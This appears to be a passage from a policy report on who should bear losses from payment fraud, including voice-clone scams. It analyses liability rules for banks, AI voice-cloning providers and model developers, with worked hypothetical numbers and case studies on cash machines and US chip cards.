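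Robert Cooter and Edward Rubin applied this kind of reasoning to consumer payments in 1987. Facciolo's *Unauthorized Payment Transactions and Who Should Bear the Losses* lists their three principles as loss spreading, loss reduction and loss imposition. A bank with a million customers can spread a $5,000 loss at half a cent each, but the victim cannot spread it. Loss reduction means making whoever can prevent fraud bear the loss. Loss imposition concerns the cost of settling who pays.

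Cooter and Rubin concluded that the bank should bear the whole loss if only the bank could have reduced it. If the customer could also have reduced it, they favored splitting the loss regardless of fault, with a low cap on the customer's share. The $50 limit in Regulation E and Britain's £100 excess resemble this arrangement. But they were writing about invalid payments, so their conclusion applies much better to Case C than to Case D.

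Ten years later, Rubin returned to the cost of settling disputes in *The Code, the Consumer, and the Institutional Structure of the Common Law*. He argues that consumers often cannot afford to start a lawsuit, and that a business will usually outspend those who do. He suggests remedies such as attorney's fees and public enforcement. The cost of suing affects prevention as well as fairness, because a company that expects nobody to sue has no reason to fear liability.

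### Moral hazard

People take less care when someone else bears the loss, which economists call moral hazard. Banks usually raise it as an objection to refunding consumers. Ronald Mann, another law professor whom Facciolo discusses, gives several reasons why consumers might stay careful even with full protection. Getting a refund is a nuisance, customers may doubt that the bank will pay, and many do not know their rights. Early evidence from Britain fits the point about customers not knowing their rights.

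Making customers pay for carelessness also works only if they can respond by taking more care. Facciolo repeats an anecdote about a couple who failed for five years to notice a pornography website taking $75 a month from their account. Losing their own money did not make them read their statements. Public Citizen's *Should banks bear the burden of Zelle scams?* accepts that consumers could avoid their losses by being extremely careful. But extreme care is burdensome. A person who always hung up and called back before helping a relative would rarely lose money to a voice clone, and would also treat many real emergencies as suspected frauds.

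Moral hazard affects banks too. If the customer bears the loss, the bank is the one spending someone else's money.

### An invented example

In a hypothetical example, suppose criminals will trick one bank's customers into making ten payments of $20,000 next year, all to accounts at a second bank, for an expected loss of $200,000. The payer's bank could hold unusual payments and phone the customers, which would cost $70,000 and stop six frauds. The payee's bank could screen its accounts for money mules, which would cost $20,000 and stop three. Each control would be worth buying on its own, since holding payments would prevent $120,000 in losses and screening accounts would prevent $60,000.

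If the payers bear the loss, neither bank saves anything by acting, so neither acts. If the payer's bank bears the whole loss, it spends $70,000 to save $120,000, and the payee's bank still does nothing.

If the two banks split the loss equally, only the payee's bank acts. The payer's bank would have to spend $70,000 on its control to save $60,000, its half of the losses the control prevents. The payee's bank would spend $20,000 to save $30,000. An equal split therefore stops three frauds, while putting the whole loss on the payer's bank stops six.

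| Who pays for the frauds | Payer's bank saves by acting (cost $70,000) | Payee's bank saves by acting (cost $20,000) | Who acts | Remaining fraud plus cost of controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payers | $0 | $0 | Neither | $200,000 |
| Payer's bank | $120,000 | $0 | Payer's bank | $150,000 |
| Both banks equally | $60,000 | $30,000 | Payee's bank | $160,000 |
| Payer's bank 60%, payee's bank 40% | $72,000 | $24,000 | Both | $110,000 |
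| Each bank, for frauds its missing control would have stopped | $120,000 | $60,000 | Both | $110,000 |

The last two rows assume that the controls catch different frauds. If the payee's bank caught only frauds that the payer's bank would have stopped anyway, the $20,000 it spends would be wasted.

A fixed share can work, but only if it suits the costs. Here the payer's bank needs to bear more than 58% of the loss before it will act, and the payee's bank more than a third, so a 60–40 split is enough for both. If holding payments cost $85,000, the payer's bank would need to bear 71%, and no split would make both banks act, even though both controls would still be worth buying. If holding payments cost $50,000, an equal split would be enough. A regulator rarely knows these costs, and they differ from bank to bank. A fixed share is attractive because it lets two banks settle a claim without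 arguing about fault.

Liability for breach of a set duty avoids the problem of diluted savings, because each bank pays for all the losses its own missing control would have prevented. But the regulator has to choose the right controls and the right penalty. Suppose holding payments actually costs $130,000 and prevents $120,000 in losses. A bank liable only for the six preventable frauds would sensibly decline to buy the control, but a bank liable for all ten would buy it to avoid a $200,000 bill, wasting $10,000.

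Fixed duties also give a bank no reason to do more than they require. One fraud still gets through when both banks comply, and the payer bears that loss. If a new control could stop it for $5,000, neither bank would gain by buying it. A bank that also had to bear half of any remaining loss would buy the control to avoid a $10,000 loss. A rule can therefore combine duties with a share of the remaining loss.

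In theory, the banks could reach the best result on their own. If the payer's bank bore the whole loss, it would pay the payee's bank $30,000 to screen accounts, since screening would save it $60,000. Thousands of banks cannot negotiate such deals one by one, but a payment network can write a single rule for all its members. *Cybersecurity in the Payment Card Industry* argues that card payments probably have no single least-cost avoider and that private parties can coordinate prevention better than a public body. Levitin (2011) is more skeptical in *Private Disordering*, arguing that card networks' rules often put losses on the party least sensitive to price, whether or not it could prevent them. He defends the federal caps on consumers' liability. His warning seems especially relevant to a bank-owned network like Zelle.

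### Banks

The payer's bank can stop accepting payment orders by phone, require approval on a registered device or hold suspicious payments. Article 4A gives it a reason to do some of this, but only up to a point, because the "commercially reasonable" test works as a safe harbor that protects a bank once it meets certain conditions. A bank that is sure it meets them gains little from a better procedure. The customer would benefit from one but cannot install it.

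Strict liability would give the bank a reason to keep improving its fraud controls. Unlike a negligence rule, it would also make the bank consider how much risky business it does. Under negligence, a bank that handles telephone orders carefully does not pay for the frauds that still get through, so it has no reason to ask whether it should take telephone orders at all.

A negligence rule can also let banks set their own standard, as the "commercially reasonable" test partly does. Facciolo notes that the law on checks defines ordinary care by the practice of other banks in the area.

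The payee's bank can screen new customers, watch for accounts that receive money from strangers and pass it on, and read its own warnings. American law gives it little reason to do so, as *Studco* showed. The simplest way to give it a reason is to let the payer's bank recover refunds from it, as in Britain. If the payer's bank has to prove fault, it will sue only over large sums, and the payee's bank can ignore the risk on small ones. A fixed share without fault covers small sums too, but a bank with excellent controls then pays the same share of each loss as a bank with none, and its controls save it money only by reducing the number of losses.

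Liability can also make banks too cautious. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a bank bears all of a $20,000 fraud loss, and that holding an honest payment costs it $20 in staff time and goodwill. The bank gains by holding any payment with more than about a 1 in 1,000 chance of fraud. If the delay also costs the honest customer $180, perhaps because she misses a deadline, holding the payment is worthwhile overall only when the chance of fraud exceeds about 1 in 100. The bank would hold too many payments because it ignores the customer's $180. If it bore only half the fraud loss, its threshold would rise to about 1 in 500, which is better but still too low.

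Competition limits how often banks block customers, since customers can leave. Customers whom other banks do not want either, such as new arrivals with irregular payments, are most likely to suffer. A bank can also reduce its risk by refusing them accounts.

Liability gives small firms less reason to prevent harm that exceeds their capital, because a firm cannot lose more than it has. Imagine a payments start-up with $1 million in capital and a one in ten chance each year that a mule ring will move $5 million of stolen money through its accounts. The expected harm is $500,000 a year, but the start-up can lose at most its $1 million, so its own expected loss is $100,000. It will not buy a $200,000 control that would prevent the harm entirely. Raising its liability from $5 million to $10 million would not change that decision. Minimum capital, compulsory insurance or direct supervision might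 change it, and an insurer would have reason to charge more for weak controls. However, refunds could also bankrupt sound small firms with thin margins.

### Tool providers

A provider can make the speaker record a specific consent statement, refuse scripts in which a panicked grandchild begs for bail, close accounts after a complaint, keep records and mark its audio as artificial. Edelman (2010) argues more generally in *Least-Cost Avoiders in Online Fraud and Abuse* that people who run online systems could prevent or reduce much of the harm their users suffer. A consent check probably costs a provider more in customers who give up halfway through than in software.

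Strict liability would change AI cloning services more than banks. If a provider charges $5 for a clone, and one clone in 1,000 leads to a $5,000 loss, covering those losses would use up all its revenue. It would have to check its users, charge more or close.

Strict liability gives the provider a reason to prevent fraud only if victims can find the provider, and they usually can't. If only one victim in 50 can prove which tool made the voice, a $5,000 fraud costs the provider $100 on average. It would not spend $300 to prevent each fraud, even though doing so would save others far more. The provider can lower the odds of being identified further by not marking its audio and not keeping records. Strict liability alone would therefore penalize the providers that are easiest to trace.

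Negligence has the same problem, and courts would also have to decide what a careful provider does. If judges looked to common practice, as they do with banks, they might find a tick box good enough.

A safe harbor can reverse the incentive to hide. If the law protected only providers that checked consent, marked their audio, kept records and acted on complaints, a provider would want to be traceable to prove it had complied. But lawmakers would have to keep these requirements up to date. A rule that accepted any live recording as proof of consent would have accepted Resemble AI's check, which Consumer Reports easily bypassed.

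A recovery claim could deal with the cost of suing. Suppose a bank has refunded 40 customers who each lost $5,000 to voice clones made on the same website. Unlike any single victim, the bank has a $200,000 claim, lawyers on staff and, if the customers kept them, 40 recordings to compare. The recovery claim would need legislation, because a bank that simply took over its customers' claims would also take on their weaknesses, including the rule against recovering purely financial loss.

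Providers, like banks, can block legitimate customers. Someone who has lost the ability to speak may want to rebuild her voice from old recordings, but she cannot read a consent statement aloud. A provider that risks $5,000 on a $5 sale has a strong reason to turn her away.

Criminals who are turned away may also go elsewhere. Suppose a consent check costs a provider $30,000 a year and deters ten criminals who would each have stolen $5,000. If all ten give up, the check prevents $50,000 in theft. If seven of them switch to a foreign website or a free download, it prevents only $15,000 and is not worth its cost. It breaks even if six give up. Some honest customers would also leave, which would shrink the careful provider and enlarge its careless rivals. The value of the check therefore depends heavily on how many criminals would switch, and that probably depends on how much trouble the alternatives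 are. A fraudster who makes hundreds of calls a week will go to more trouble to switch than one who tries the trick once.

### Tool developers

A developer that licenses its model to providers can require a consent check, inspect how licensees use the model and cut off those that break the rules. But if the law made only providers liable, the developer could still supply small companies that would go bankrupt before paying any victim. Making the developer liable for what its insolvent licensees owed would give it a reason to choose licensees carefully or require them to carry insurance.

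The developer of an open-weight model loses its influence once it publishes the files, so liability can affect only what it does before then. The developer might test the model for misuse, train it so that its ordinary output carries a mark, or release it only through a service it controls. A negligence rule aimed at the release decision would encourage the first two steps at moderate cost.

Strict liability would have a much larger effect. A university group that gives a model away earns nothing from the thousands of people who use it honestly, but it would have to pay for the losses caused by every criminal who uses it. The group would probably stop publishing, even if the model did far more good than harm. Developers who are anonymous or have no money would continue as before, so new models would come disproportionately from people who can't be identified or can't pay.

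### Cash machines in the US and Britain

The best-known test of the theory comes from disputes over cash machines. In the 1980s and early 1990s, customers in the United States and Britain complained of withdrawals they had not made. Anderson's *Liability and Computer Security* describes how differently banks in the two countries had to respond. In *Judd v. Citibank*, an American judge ruled that the bank could not simply claim its system was infallible, because no customer could disprove that claim. After that, American banks had to refund a disputed withdrawal unless they could prove the customer was attempting fraud. British banks told customers that they were lying or mistaken, or that a friend or relative had used the card.

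In America, customers' false claims cost the average bank only about $15,000 a year, though British bankers predicted that an American-style rule would bring a large number of them. Banks in riskier areas such as New York and Los Angeles installed cameras to settle disputes.

Anderson also found that American banks spent less on security than British banks, even though American banks were liable and so had more reason to spend. British banks bought hardware security modules, tamper-resistant computers that keep customers' PINs hidden from the bank's own programmers. According to Anderson's *Why Cryptosystems Fail*, only about 300 of at least 1,000 American processing centers had bought them by late 1990. American banks still suffered less fraud than British banks.

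In *Security Economics*, Anderson recalls the economist Hal Varian suggesting that British banks were a classic case of moral hazard. They did not have to pay for fraud, so they became careless. Staff who stole from customers knew that nobody would believe the complaints, and the banks kept no central records that would have shown a pattern. Anderson concluded that the banks' security modules served mainly as evidence against customers. In one case, a policeman disputed six withdrawals totaling £460, and the bank had him prosecuted for attempted deception. The trial revealed that the bank had left 150 to 200 other disputed transactions uninvestigated. The court still convicted him, and Anderson hoped an appeal would overturn the verdict.

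Anderson was an expert witness for customers suing British banks, and he relied on interviews, victims' statements and published cases rather than matched data from the two countries. The difference in fraud may also have had other causes. But the finding about spending is hard to explain unless banks were spending for reasons other than safety. A bank today could likewise buy a clone detector to look good to a judge and then ignore its alerts.

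The $15,000 figure is a weaker guide to voice cloning, because a camera can show who stood at a cash machine but not whether the customer in Case D really heard a fake relative.

### Chip cards after 2015

The American card networks used liability to spread chip cards. From October 1, 2015, a shop that could not read a chip card bore the loss when a criminal used a counterfeit copy of one. Previously, the bank that issued the card bore that loss. If both sides had adopted chips, or neither had, the loss stayed with the bank. This is liability for breach of a set duty, except that private companies wrote the rule.

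Shops responded much as the theory predicts. A new terminal cost roughly $500 to $1,000, according to a Mercatus Center paper, so a shop that expected to lose $100 a year to counterfeit cards had little reason to buy one. eWeek's *Retail, Certification Delays Slow Chip-Card Changeover* reports a survey taken after the deadline in which only 44% of merchants had chip terminals and 29% used them. Some were waiting for certification, and others had decided that fraud was cheaper than upgrading. Chip payments still rose from less than 5% of in-person debit and credit card spending in 2015 to nearly 90% in 2022, according to research the Kansas City Fed published in 2025.

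Fraud followed a different path. The figures here are cents of fraud per $100 spent on in-person debit card payments. The 2023 figures come from a February 2026 update by the Kansas City Fed.

| Type of network and fraud | 2015 | 2021 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visa and Mastercard type, counterfeit cards | 9.0 | 9.1 | 8.0 |
| Visa and Mastercard type, lost or stolen cards | 1.6 | 4.5 | 4.8 |
| Networks that traditionally require a PIN, counterfeit cards | 3.2 | 1.7 | 2.2 |
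| Networks that traditionally require a PIN, lost or stolen cards | 1.1 | 1.6 | 2.2 |

The new rule rewarded shops for installing chip terminals, and they installed them. But American cards kept their magnetic stripes, so criminals could copy the stripe onto a fake card and damage its chip to make the terminal read the stripe instead. The rule didn't apply to gas stations, where criminals often steal card data at the pump, until October 2020. Most other countries paired chips with PINs, while networks like Visa and Mastercard in the US relied on signatures and then dropped those in 2018, which helps explain the rise in fraud with stolen cards. In Australia and France, counterfeit fraud was around 0.1 cents per $100 in 2021.

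Counterfeit fraud might have grown much faster without the change, and the figures cover only the larger banks' cards, which account for about two-thirds of debit spending. Still, the data show that a duty to install one device can be fully met without defeating the fraud it was aimed at. A legal duty to use voice-clone detectors could have the same result if criminals could avoid the detectors by asking for a text chat.

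Chip cards were also expected to push criminals online, as had happened in many other countries. *Card-Not-Present Fraud Rates in the United States* (Hayashi, 2025) found no such surge. One possible reason is that in-person fraud was still easy, so criminals had less need to move. Another is that American companies already had good tools against online fraud by 2015. The same research describes a second liability rule, under which a merchant that verifies an online buyer through a system called 3D Secure passes the loss to the card's issuer. Relatively few American merchants use it, and it seems that some don't find the protection worth the extra step at checkout.

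Cardholders' losses changed too. On in-person payments over networks like Visa and Mastercard, they reached 2.5 cents per $100 in 2021 and rose another 0.8 cents by 2023, though neither federal limits nor network rules on consumers' liability changed between 2011 and 2021. Hayashi suggests that banks may have made refunds harder to get, or that customers may have become slower to report fraud, but the cause is unknown.
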